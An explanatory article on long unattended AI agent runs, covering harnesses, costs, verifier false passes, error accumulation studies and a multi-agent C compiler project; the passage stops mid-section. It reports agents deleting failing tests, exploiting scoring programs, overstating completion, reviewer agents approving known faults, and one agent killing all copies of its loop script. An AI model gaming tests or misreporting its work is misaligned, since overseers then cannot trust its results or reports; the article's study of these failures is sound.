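# Long unattended runs of AI models, and whether their output can be used without human review

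## What a long unattended run is and what it takes to trust one

In a long unattended run, an AI model spends hours or days producing something, such as a program, a research paper or a mathematical proof, and no person reads or corrects the work before it finishes. In a related practice, the bulk run, a model works on many separate tasks, or makes many separate attempts at one, and somebody collects and sorts the results afterwards. Both raise the question of whether people can use the output (the artifact) without reading it first.

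OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* describes one such run. An OpenAI employee gave Codex, the company's coding tool, an empty code repository and full access, and asked it to build a design tool from scratch. The model, GPT-5.3-Codex, worked for about 25 hours without interruption, used about 13 million tokens and wrote about 30,000 lines of code. The finished program had a canvas for drawing screens, live collaboration across browser tabs, comments, a history of snapshots and an export function. The employee called the run an experiment and the program "not perfect or production-ready", though good enough to open and test. This assessment comes from OpenAI, which sells Codex.

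### How a harness turns single replies into a 25-hour run

A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, roughly three quarters of an English word. The context window is the amount of text, in tokens, that a model can process at once, including the answer it is writing. An agent is a model that acts in repeated steps through tools, such as a command line. The harness is the program around the model that makes this possible.

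*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps in Codex. The harness sends the model a prompt containing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. After a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The cycle ends when the model returns a message without a tool call.

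The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so anything it needs to know about a long job must be in the prompt or in a file it can open. By default, the run ends when the model writes something like "I added the file you asked for", even if the work is unfinished.

A 25-hour run also doesn't fit in one context window. GPT-6 Astra's window holds 1,050,000 tokens, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and 13 million tokens would fill it about twelve times. The quality of a model's output also declines well before the window is full. A long run is therefore a series of shorter ones, and most of the engineering goes into carrying the work from one to the next.

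The simplest way to make the chain is a short script that programmers call the Ralph loop. Osmani (2026), in *Long-running Agents*, lists what it does, which comes to roughly this:

1. Take the next unfinished task from a list in a file.
2. Build a prompt from the task, the relevant context and any standing notes.
3. Call the agent.
4. Run the tests or other checks.
5. Write what happened into a progress file.
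6. Mark the task as done, failed or blocked, and start again.

Each pass begins with an empty context window, so the agent relies on the files for continuity. The 25-hour run used a fuller set. A specification fixed the goals, non-goals, hard constraints and conditions for counting the work as done. A plan divided the job into milestones, each small enough for one pass and each with commands to check it. Under the runbook, the agent had to follow the plan, keep its changes narrow and repair any failed check before moving on. A status file recorded progress, decisions and known faults. The employee rated these files the most important technique of the run, so a good deal of human thought about what to build went in before the unattended part began.

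The same approach works outside programming. Slack's *Managing context in long-run agentic applications* describes teams of agents that investigate security alerts over hundreds of model calls. One agent directs the investigation and keeps a journal of decisions, hypotheses and open questions, while another scores the evidence and assembles a timeline. Slack passes only these documents from one agent invocation to the next, without any message history.

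When a session outgrows its context window, the harness can compact the history, replacing it with a shorter summary so the same agent can continue. It can also reset, clearing the window and starting a fresh agent from a handoff file. Anthropic reported in an engineering post on harness design that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it neared the limit, and that compaction did not prevent this, so the harness needed resets. Claude Opus 4.5 largely stopped doing this and Anthropic removed the resets, an example of how quickly advice about harnesses goes out of date.

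Summaries lose details, however, and nobody knows at the time of compaction which ones a later step will need. Osmani describes how a goal drifts from the original when it is summarised repeatedly, and he considers this the most common reason that an agent does something nobody asked for. The hosted service described in Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* avoids this problem by keeping a log of every event outside the context window. The harness can reread any part of the log, and if the harness crashes, a new one can resume from the last event.

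Agents that work at the same time usually get separate working copies of the project so that they do not overwrite each other's files. Coordinating them is harder than separating them. Version control, usually git, stores each change as a commit that a later session can inspect or undo. The harness can also check commits for regressions, which are things that worked before a change and fail after it. Near the end of one Anthropic project, the agent frequently broke existing functions when it added new ones, so the engineer added a pipeline that tested new commits against the existing code.

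Stopping rules have to keep an agent from stopping too early and from running indefinitely. To prevent early stops, Osmani recommends writing testable completion criteria into a file before the agent starts, and some harnesses make the agent check whether it is really done each time it claims to be. Anthropic has also used prompts that forbid removing or editing tests, because agents tend to delete failing tests to get a pass. Hard spending caps end runs that would otherwise continue. Osmani warns that without a cap, an agent can spend a week's budget in an afternoon.

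Agents acted outside their assigned tasks in 2026, so a run's permissions matter as well as its output. The usual protection is a sandbox, a closed environment that limits which folders and networks the agent's commands can reach. It may cover less than a user expects. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies only to Codex's own command-line tool, and that tools a user connects from elsewhere must enforce their own limits. Anthropic's hosted service adds protection by keeping passwords and access tokens outside the sandbox, and a separate program fetches them when an outside service needs them. The design-tool run had "full access", which is easier to accept on an empty repository than on a company's live systems.

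### What a run costs

The harness sends the whole prompt again at every step, so a run can consume far more tokens than its text contains. For example, if an agent starts with a 10,000-token prompt and makes 100 calls, each adding 2,000 tokens, the last prompt is 208,000 tokens long, but the harness has sent 10.9 million tokens in total. At GPT-6 Astra's list price of $10 per million input tokens, that costs $109. Providers reduce this cost by caching, which means they reuse the computation for the unchanged beginning of a prompt and charge less for it. With Astra's cached price of $1 per million tokens, the same run costs about $13. These figures exclude output tokens, which are charged at a higher rate.

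The table shows what runs of 300,000 and 13 million tokens would cost at OpenAI's current list prices. The low end of each range is the cost if every token is cached input, and the high end is the cost if every token is output. Real runs cost something in between.

| Model | Input / cached / output, per million tokens | 300,000 tokens | 13 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $1 / $50 | $0.30 to $15 | $13 to $650 |
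| GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $0.20 / $10 | $0.06 to $3 | $2.60 to $130 |
| GPT-5.3 | $1.75 / $0.175 / $14 | $0.05 to $4.20 | $2.28 to $182 |

GPT-5.3 is the nearest entry to the model in the 25-hour run, so that run probably cost between a few dollars and $182. It could have cost more if the 13 million tokens leave out text the model reread from the cache. Anthropic reports that a run in which Claude Opus 4.6 built a music-production program took about four hours and cost about $124.

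Other suppliers' prices are comparable. Willison (2026) notes in *GPT-6 Astra* that Astra costs the same as Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. Rereading cached text has become especially cheap. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million cached tokens for both Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, which is a twentieth of the ordinary input price for Opus and a fortieth for Fable. Token counts are not exactly comparable across models, though. Anthropic estimates that Claude models from Opus 4.7 on may use up to 35% more tokens for the same text.

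A few hundred thousand tokens is therefore a small run now. It fits into a single Astra context window and costs at most about $15. If a line of code takes around ten tokens, the finished design tool is about 300,000 tokens long, which suggests that the vast majority of the 13 million tokens went to reading, planning, testing and repair.

Human reading has not sped up in the same way, so people are tempted to skip it. At 300 lines an hour, a person would need 100 hours to read the design tool's 30,000 lines, four times as long as the model took to write them.

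### Four questions about the result

Anyone who uses a run's output without reviewing it relies on a verifier, which is whatever determines whether the output is acceptable. For software, this is usually a set of tests. It can also be a reference implementation, an existing program whose behaviour counts as correct. The new program and the reference are often compared by fuzzing, which means running both on large numbers of automatically generated inputs. For mathematics, the verifier can be a proof checker. A verifier can also be another model or a person.

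An announcement that a run's output is "verified" may be based on any of these. Four questions still need separate answers: whether the output passes its tests, whether it does what the user wanted, whether somebody can maintain it, and whether the model reported its work accurately.

A program can pass plausible tests and still not work. Anthropic had a single agent build a program for making video games, and the screens looked right. When an Anthropic engineer started a game, the characters appeared but didn't respond to the controls, because the link between them and the part of the program that runs the game was broken. In an early version of the music program, the record button switched on and off but didn't record any sound. It would have passed a test that pressed the button and checked whether its state changed.

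The best measurement of this gap comes from METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, took patches that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. This benchmark uses automated tests to decide whether patches for real problems in open-source projects are correct. Four active maintainers of three of those projects reviewed 296 of the patches without knowing who or what had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. That figure is adjusted for the reviewers' own inconsistency, because they accepted only 68% of a set of human-written patches that the projects had merged.

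Some rejections were about style and project standards, which affect how easy the code is to maintain. Others were more serious: the maintainers found that a patch did not fix the problem or that it broke other code. METR cautions that the agents, unlike human contributors, had one attempt and no feedback, and it thinks better prompting would remove many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the share of patches rejected may well be lower today. But the human solutions to these problems changed only about 17 lines on average, and a program of 30,000 lines has many more places where code can pass the tests without doing what the user wanted.

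Accurate reporting matters even when the code is good, because the person who comes back after 25 hours starts from the agent's status file. The evidence that agents overstate what they have done is mostly testimony from people who build harnesses, but their accounts are consistent. Osmani finds that models report being done more often than they should when asked. Anthropic finds that agents praise their own work even when a human can see that it is mediocre.

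Model review helps with this problem but does not solve it. In model review, a second model instance that did not write the work looks for faults in it. In early trials at Anthropic, the reviewing agent found real faults, explained them away and approved the work anyway. Its grades seemed reasonable only after several rounds of rewriting its instructions. Slack's reviewing agent has scored 170,000 findings from Slack's investigating agents and put slightly over a quarter of them below the threshold for "plausible". It judged that 15.4% of all the findings had no evidence behind them or misread the evidence. These scores also come from a model, so they give only an estimate of the error rate, which could be too high or too low.

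### How a good verifier lets through bad work

A false pass is a wrong artifact that the verifier accepts. A verifier that accepts only 2% of wrong artifacts may still not be strict enough if it checks many of them.

Suppose that agents make 1,000 attempts at some task and 10% of the attempts are right. The verifier accepts all 100 right ones and 2% of the 900 wrong ones, which is 18. Of the 118 accepted artifacts, about 15% are wrong. Now take a harder task, on which only 1% of attempts are right. The same verifier accepts 10 right artifacts and about 20 wrong ones, so about 66% of what it accepts is wrong. In general, if p is the share of attempts that are right and f is the share of wrong attempts that pass,

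wrong share of accepted artifacts = (1 − p) × f / (p + (1 − p) × f)

The calculation assumes that every right attempt passes. If the verifier also rejected half of the right attempts, the 15% would become 26%. The calculation also assumes that f stays at 2% on the harder task, which is probably generous, and that the harness repeats independent attempts until one passes. Extra attempts then make it more likely that something passes, but not that the accepted attempt is right. On the harder task, the harness needs about 34 attempts on average to get an acceptance, and two out of three acceptances are mistakes. A real coding agent instead reads the failed test and edits the same program until the test passes. The percentages are therefore a guide to the direction of the effect, not a forecast for any particular run.

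Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested the idea on two collections of short programming exercises. They let models try each exercise many times, accepted the solutions that passed the ordinary tests, and then ran those solutions through a much more extensive hidden set. Weaker models, which are right less often, had a larger share of wrong solutions among those that passed the ordinary tests. For some of them the share was so large that even unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, a strong model at the time. The models are now old and the exercises were tiny, so the sizes of these effects will not carry over to a 25-hour run, but the ceiling will still exist because it follows from the arithmetic for any verifier that passes some wrong solutions.

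Retrying causes a further problem in bulk runs, because they mix easy tasks with hard ones. A batch might have a 50% chance of a right attempt on half its tasks and a 1% chance on the other half. With the same verifier, which accepts 2% of wrong attempts, 5.5% of the accepted artifacts are wrong after one attempt at each task. If the harness keeps retrying until every task has an accepted artifact, 34% are wrong, because the easy tasks are finished early and almost all the later acceptances come from the hard ones. Stroebl and colleagues saw the same rise in their data. When they assumed that a wrong solution does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the best policy for all four models they examined was to give up after five attempts or fewer, even if computing were free.

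So the same verifier deserves less trust on harder tasks. For at most 5% of accepted artifacts to be wrong, f must be below about 0.6% when one attempt in ten is right, and below about 0.05% when one in a hundred is. A second verifier helps only to the extent that it catches mistakes the first one misses, and two sets of tests written from the same specification are likely to miss the same cases.

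*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) contrasts proof checkers with unit tests, which run a program on some inputs without examining its code. Stroebl and colleagues treat a proof checker as never passing a wrong proof. If that is right, retrying until a proof passes costs only money, although somebody still has to confirm that the statement it checked is the one people wanted proved.

Most long runs have nothing that strict to rely on, and their tasks also tend to be harder. A model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, so researchers describe a model by its time horizon, the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. If a set of tests works well for hour-long tasks and nobody improves it, a larger share of the work that passes will be wrong when the tasks take a week.

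## Experiments on how errors build up over long runs

A model has more chances to fail in a long run than in a short one. Suppose a run has 1,000 steps, each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, and a single failure ruins the result. The whole run then succeeds with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If each step succeeds only 99% of the time, the run succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts.

By the same arithmetic, a small improvement in the success rate per step allows much longer runs. If that rate is p, a model has an even chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps without a failure. That is 69 steps at 99%, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that a rise from 99% to 99.9% would look tiny on a benchmark of short tasks, even though it allows runs ten times longer.

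The calculation assumes that every step fails at the same rate, independently of the others, and that mistakes never get fixed. An agent that runs tests and fixes the errors they reveal breaks the last assumption, so for a real run p should be the chance that a step leaves no error that lasts to the end. It is harder to tell whether the failure rate stays the same over a run, and the evidence is mixed.

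### The half-life model

Steps are awkward to count in real work, because one tool call may change a single word or rewrite a file. METR's time horizons avoid the problem because they measure tasks in human time. Building on them, Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a fixed chance of failing in each minute of that human time. Statisticians call the chance of failing in the next moment, given success so far, the hazard rate. A constant hazard rate produces the same curve as radioactive decay:

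success rate on a task of length t = 2^(−t/T)

Here T is the 50% time horizon, which acts as the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

Solving 2^(−t/T) = q for t gives the horizon for any success rate q, which is t = T × ln(q)/ln(0.5). This is about 0.32T for 80%, 0.0145T for 99%, and T/700 for 99.9%. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would have an 80% horizon of a little over three hours, but a 99% horizon of under nine minutes. The 99% figure matters more to someone who plans to use the output without reading it.

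Ord found that this curve fitted METR's results for several models about as well as the two-parameter curve METR had used. He judged the fit from METR's charts and called for a formal statistical comparison. If success rates do follow this curve, that suggests long tasks are chains of subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents rarely recover from an early failure.

### What the misfit suggests

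The results for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, fit the half-life model badly. On the first version of METR's task suite, Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, a ratio of about 0.09. The half-life model predicts a ratio of 0.32, which would make the 80% horizon 93 minutes.

Some of this gap could be noise. Aigazine reported that the confidence interval for the 50% horizon ran from just under 2 hours to over 20 hours, and a true value of 2 hours would put the predicted 80% horizon at 39 minutes. But other models' 80% horizons are also shorter than predicted. METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while a constant hazard rate implies a factor of about three. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 14 hours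 30 minutes and its 80% horizon at 1 hour 3 minutes, a factor of about 14. Agents do worse on short tasks than the half-life model predicts, and better on very long ones.

One explanation is that the hazard rate falls during a task, so an agent that has survived the first few hours is less likely to fail in the next one. Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has a parameter that equals 1 if the hazard rate is constant and is below 1 if it falls. The AI models clustered around 0.6, and humans came out at about 0.37. Ord had assumed a constant rate, but this result persuaded him to drop that assumption in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026).

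However, the same curve can appear when no task has a falling hazard rate. Suppose that 40% of tasks are hard for an agent, with a half-life of 30 minutes, and the other 60% are easy, with a half-life of 18 hours. The agent then succeeds on 80% of 27-minute tasks and on 50% of tasks lasting 4 hours 49 minutes, which matches both figures for Opus 4.5. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves more generally that curves of the kinds METR and Hamilton fitted can never rule out a hazard rate that rises within each task.

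Repeated runs of the same task can help test whether the hazard rate is constant. If it is, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed as often as one run of a two-hour task does. This holds even if some tasks are harder than others, as long as the mix of difficulty is the same at every task length. If the hazard rate falls during a task, two successes should be rarer than that. Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs and found no clear sign of a falling rate for any model. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, two successes were more common than they would be under a constant rate, which suggests a rising rate.

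That result is tentative. It depends on assumptions, including that runs of a task are independent once its difficulty is fixed. In METR's newer data, the result disappears when the analysis includes only tasks that METR timed people on. A rising rate could also mean that an agent's difficulty with a task grows faster than the time the task takes a human. AI models did much of the derivation and coding for Zhao's paper, although Zhao checked the proofs and results.

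For bulk runs, how much tasks differ in difficulty may matter more than whether the hazard rate rises or falls. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which the agent either always succeeded or always failed in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs. If the runs had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%. A second attempt at a failed task is therefore less likely to succeed than the agent's average suggests, and retries produce the most false passes on the tasks that keep failing.

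The 99% horizon remains almost unknown. For Opus 4.5, the half-life model gives about four minutes, a Weibull curve through the two measured points gives about two and a half seconds, and the kind of curve METR uses gives about seven seconds. None of these estimates deserves much trust. METR wrote in its original study that its data cannot support confident estimates even at 95%.

### METR's latest horizons and the problem of cheating

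METR has since moved to a larger suite of tasks, and in March 2026 it corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. It now estimates the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. METR (2026) noted in January that the larger suite contained few tasks that the latest models could not do. If a model passes nearly every task, the results give little information about the task length at which its success rate would drop to 50%.

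The time horizon also depends on what counts as a success. An agent can sometimes get a passing score by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the task. METR can count such a run as a success or a failure, or leave it out. Its June 2026 estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depends on this choice, and METR does not regard the figures as robust.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that a model passes 60% of eight-hour tasks and that half of those passes are cheats. If its success rate falls with task length as gradually as that of Opus 4.5, its 50% horizon is about 16 hours when cheats count as successes, about 5 hours when METR excludes the cheating runs, and just under 2 hours when they count as failures. The estimates differ this much because the success rate falls slowly with task length, so a modest change in the rate moves the 50% point a long way.

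Time horizons are a poor guide to whether a particular 25-hour run has worked. They measure how long tasks take people rather than how long the model runs, and they are based on tasks that a program can score and success rates that few people would accept without checking the result. Controlled experiments cover much simpler work, but they can show where errors come from.

### Adding numbers for many turns

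Sinha and colleagues wanted a task that required no planning or outside knowledge, so that any failure would be a failure to carry out instructions. They gave models a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, a model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. In the main test, they used models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters from two openly available families, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, and ran each model on 100 sequences.

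All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even for the best of them, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69. The researchers also scored each turn separately by checking whether the model had updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. This accuracy fell as the task went on.

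The decline might come from the longer inputs or from the errors they contain. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial histories containing a controlled share of wrong totals. When the history had no errors, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were still nearly perfect at turn 100. As the share of errors rose, their accuracy at turn 100 fell. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. Language models learn in training to continue a text in a likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more mistakes.

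Reasoning models, which write out intermediate work before they answer, did not show the effect. Qwen3 models in reasoning mode kept their accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers suggest two causes: training that rewards success at a task, and the removal of earlier working from the context. Their other attempts to fix the problem give some guidance for harnesses:

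- Asking models to recheck their earlier totals helped Gemma 3 models at first, but the extra text filled the context window sooner. Reasoning models often made mistakes in the recheck itself.
- Showing a model only the most recent turns helped considerably. This works here because the last total contains everything the next turn needs.
- Taking a majority vote over several answers helped only slightly.

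The benefit of a shorter history suggests another use for context resets, because they remove old mistakes from the model's input, but not errors already saved in the progress file.

Another test measured how many words a model could handle in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432, Grok 4 managed 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. If GPT-5's error rate was constant, it made about one mistake in every 10,000 additions. Without written reasoning, none of the large models tested could handle more than six words. These scores date from 2025 and come from only 20 to 50 sequences per model, so they are not a reliable guide to the abilities of models from late 2026.

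*A model of errors in transformers* (January 2026) supports the view that such failures come from execution. In its tests, models received an explicit method for several tasks, including a disk-moving puzzle with randomly labelled disks to prevent the use of memorised solutions. The decline in accuracy with length fitted an accumulation of small random errors, so it could be explained without assuming that reasoning had collapsed.

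Adding numbers is much simpler than building software, and an ordinary program would do it perfectly. The experiment also counts a corrected mistake as a failure, whereas coding agents often find and fix their mistakes. Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in more realistic work by reading annotated records of failed agent runs. They judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning, such as when an agent repeated the same fruitless search. They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective.

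### A million moves without an error

A low error rate is not enough if a task has a million steps and allows no errors. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) showed in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that a fairly weak model can complete such a task if the system around it corrects errors at every step. Most of them work at Cognizant, a technology company with an interest in multi-agent systems.

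The experiment used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. In earlier tests, reasoning models had to write out whole solutions, and their success rate dropped to zero beyond five or six disks.

The system, MAKER, made a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini for every vote on every move. The procedure for one move was roughly this:

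1. Give the model the overall strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and leave out everything else.
2. Ask for the next move and the position that results from it.
3. Discard the answer if it is longer than 750 tokens or breaks the required format.
4. Repeat until one answer has three more votes than any other.
5. Pass the winning position to the next step.

The system solved the puzzle without a single wrong move.

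Voting works because errors are rare at each step and an occasional wrong answer loses to the repeated right one. Suppose that the model answers correctly with probability p, that all its errors take the form of one rival answer, and that the winner needs a lead of k votes. The right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Meyerson and colleagues measured error rates of around one in a thousand for short answers. Without voting, that rate makes a million correct moves in a row practically impossible. If an answer must lead by three votes to be accepted, a wrong answer wins about once in a billion moves, and the whole run succeeds about 99.9% of the time. Requiring a lead of two votes would lower the success rate to about 35%. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only a few more votes at each step.

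The formula also shows that voting fails when p is below one half and the errors agree on one wrong answer, because more votes then make that answer more likely to win. If the errors are spread over many different answers, voting can still work with p below one half, as long as the right answer is more likely than any single wrong one.

The votes also have to fail independently. Meyerson and colleagues tested this by running 10,000 randomly chosen moves twice, and no move was wrong both times. At this error rate, full independence would predict almost no moves that were wrong twice, but strong dependence would probably have produced several. In the full puzzle, some moves were harder than others for no obvious reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. With lenient rules for reading answers, the first two votes were both wrong more often than independence predicted. Discarding overlong and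 badly formatted answers removed many of these shared errors.

Voting probably helped so little in the addition experiment because neither condition held. The models voted on each turn after reading the same history, so a history full of errors could push all the votes in the same direction. They also answered without written reasoning, and on turns with two words the right answer was often not their most likely one.

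MAKER also depended on several conditions that software projects usually lack. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model never had to decide what to do. Every move had one correct answer, which made votes easy to count. A short description of the disks contained all the information needed for the next step. In a large program, by contrast, two correct versions of the same function may have almost no lines in common, and an early design decision can affect code written much later.

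Each call must also handle only a small piece of the problem. If each call had to produce many moves, complete answers would match less often, and the cost of collecting enough votes would rise exponentially with the number of moves per call. Meyerson and colleagues report promising early tests in which agents also voted on how to split up a problem, but those tests covered multiplication of large numbers. *LEAD* (2026) tests a baseline that makes one move per call on the Tower of Hanoi and on a puzzle about swapping two rows of checkers. Each call receives only the current position, so old errors cannot clutter the context, but if that position is wrong, the next call has no record that would reveal the mistake.

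### What happens to a document after twenty edits

Many delegated tasks have no single right way to proceed and no automatic tests. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Microsoft researchers Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured how well models preserve a document while making substantial changes to it. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography, recipes, music notation and Python code.

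The experiment used edits that another edit can undo, so it did not need a correct version of every edit. For example, a model is asked to split a charity's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then to merge the files back into one in date order. If the model makes no mistakes, the result matches the original ledger. The main test consisted of ten such round trips, or 20 edits, on documents of roughly 3,000 to 5,000 tokens. The models also received related files that they did not need.

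For each field, the researchers wrote a program that reads a document's contents and compares them with the original. In a recipe, changing 200 grams of butter to 0.2 kilograms does not affect the score, while changing it to 800 grams lowers the score substantially. A score of 100 means all the measured content survived. The table gives results for six of the 19 models. A severe failure is a drop of at least 10 points in one round trip.

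| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with a severe failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96% |

The three best models lost about 25% of the content on average. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two edits but far apart after 20, so a short test would not have predicted the ranking. Laban and colleagues called a model ready for a field if it kept at least 98% of the content after 20 edits. Most models met that standard for Python, but the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met it in only 11 of the 52 fields.

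These losses did not build up at a constant rate. If Claude Opus 4.6 had kept 94.2% of what remained in every round trip, its final score would have been about 55, not 73. These scores are averages, and results differed widely between documents. Half of that model's runs had no severe failure, while in others a single round trip destroyed a tenth or more of the document. Such failures caused about 80% of the total damage. The stronger models had fewer severe failures, and had them later, but were no better at avoiding small errors.

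This pattern makes spot checks risky. A person who reads the first two or three edits may well find them nearly perfect and stop checking before the severe failure occurs. Damage from the strongest models is also harder to see, because they mostly kept the material but introduced errors into it. Weaker models mostly deleted material, which a reader may notice from the length alone.

Every edit took place in a new session, so these losses built up through the document rather than through self-conditioning on the chat history. Errors can build up the same way in a long coding run, through the files that one session passes to the next. Keeping the original specification unchanged is safer than letting each session rewrite it.

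Longer documents and longer workflows made the damage worse. GPT-5.4's final score was 91.4 on documents of 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of 10,000 tokens. When the researchers extended the test to 100 edits, its score on their standard documents dropped below 60 and was still falling, although more slowly. Removing the unnecessary files raised its score after 20 edits from 71.5 to 77.8.

Giving models tools lowered their average score in this experiment. With a simple harness that let them read files, write files and run code, the four models tested scored six points lower on average than without it, and GPT-5.4 fell from 71.5 to 68.3. The models still rewrote many files by hand when they could have changed them with code. Laban and colleagues describe the harness as basic, and the results probably don't predict well how models would do with a modern harness that had version control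 and a check after every edit.

The benchmark is also unusually demanding. Few people ask a model to make ten major reorganisations of a document and reverse each one, and a mistake in either half of a round trip lowers the score. The newest models it covers date from early 2026, and there appears to be no published rerun with later ones. Scores had risen quickly until then, from 14.7 for GPT-4o to 71.5 for GPT-5.4, which was released 16 months after the tested version of GPT-4o. The exact scores are probably out of date, but the difference between fields is easier to explain, because code has a strict structure and developers can train models on it with automatic checks.

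*DocOps*, a benchmark published in July 2026, found related failures in agents that edit office documents. The agents often made a plausible local change but lost track of the rest of the document, such as the order of slides or the contents of a hidden sheet. Some edits replaced formulas or broke validation rules while the page still looked right. The most common problem in the main results was that agents accepted a document because it looked right, without checking whether its formulas and other functional parts still worked. A program can check many of these properties after every edit, but someone first has to list what must stay the same.

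## A C compiler written by sixteen agents

People have already done much of this listing for C compilers. A compiler translates programmers' source code into instructions a processor can run. A miscompilation, in which the compiler silently produces wrong instructions, is serious because the source code still looks right and the error may appear only when an application fails in use.

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published by Anthropic in February 2026, describes how its researcher Nicholas Carlini had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler from scratch. He could use much stronger checks than most projects have, because C has a published standard, large public test suites and several mature compilers whose behaviour a new one can imitate. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, at a cost of just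 under $20,000. The resulting compiler is about 100,000 lines of Rust code. Anthropic sells the model, but it also released the compiler with its full history, so outside specialists could examine it.

At ten tokens per line, the finished compiler makes up less than 1% of what the agents wrote.

### How the agents shared the work

Each agent ran in a version of the Ralph loop, whose script started every session in a fresh container, a closed environment with its own files. The instructions in the prompt were to break the problem into small pieces, track its work, decide what to do next and continue until the compiler was perfect. The loop had no stopping rule, but one agent accidentally ended its own loop by shutting down every running copy of the program that executed the script.

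Carlini used no agent to plan or assign work, as some larger projects do. The agents divided it among themselves through a shared git repository:

1. An agent claims a task by writing a small text file, called a lock, into a shared folder. The file name describes the task, such as parsing "if" statements.
2. If two agents claim the same task, git forces the later one to choose another.
3. The agent works on its own copy of the code, merges in the other agents' changes and uploads the result.
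4. It removes the lock, and the loop starts a new session.

The agents had no other way to communicate. They usually picked the next most obvious problem, and an agent stuck on a bug often kept a list of failed approaches for later sessions. Their changes often conflicted, but the agents managed to resolve the conflicts. Carlini also gave some agents special roles. One merged duplicate code, which language models tend to produce, and others worked on speed, documentation or the overall design.

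Carlini spent most of his own effort on the tests and the feedback the agents got from them. An agent works towards passing whatever tests it is given, so he wanted a nearly perfect verifier. He collected good compiler test suites, wrote scripts that built open-source programs with the new compiler, and added tests when he saw the agents make a new kind of mistake.

He also had to adapt the tests to agents that start each session knowing nothing about the project. The test program printed only a few lines, to avoid filling the context window, and saved the details in a log file. It put each error and its cause on one line so that a text search would find both. Because the agents had no sense of time and would spend hours running tests, a fast option ran a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent got the same sample every time, so it could notice regressions, and the samples differed between agents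 so that they covered different tests.

### GCC as a reference implementation

This arrangement worked well while many separate tests were failing, because each agent could take a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the test suite, the agents moved on to compiling different open-source programs. They got stuck on the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Compiling the kernel is one huge task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes.

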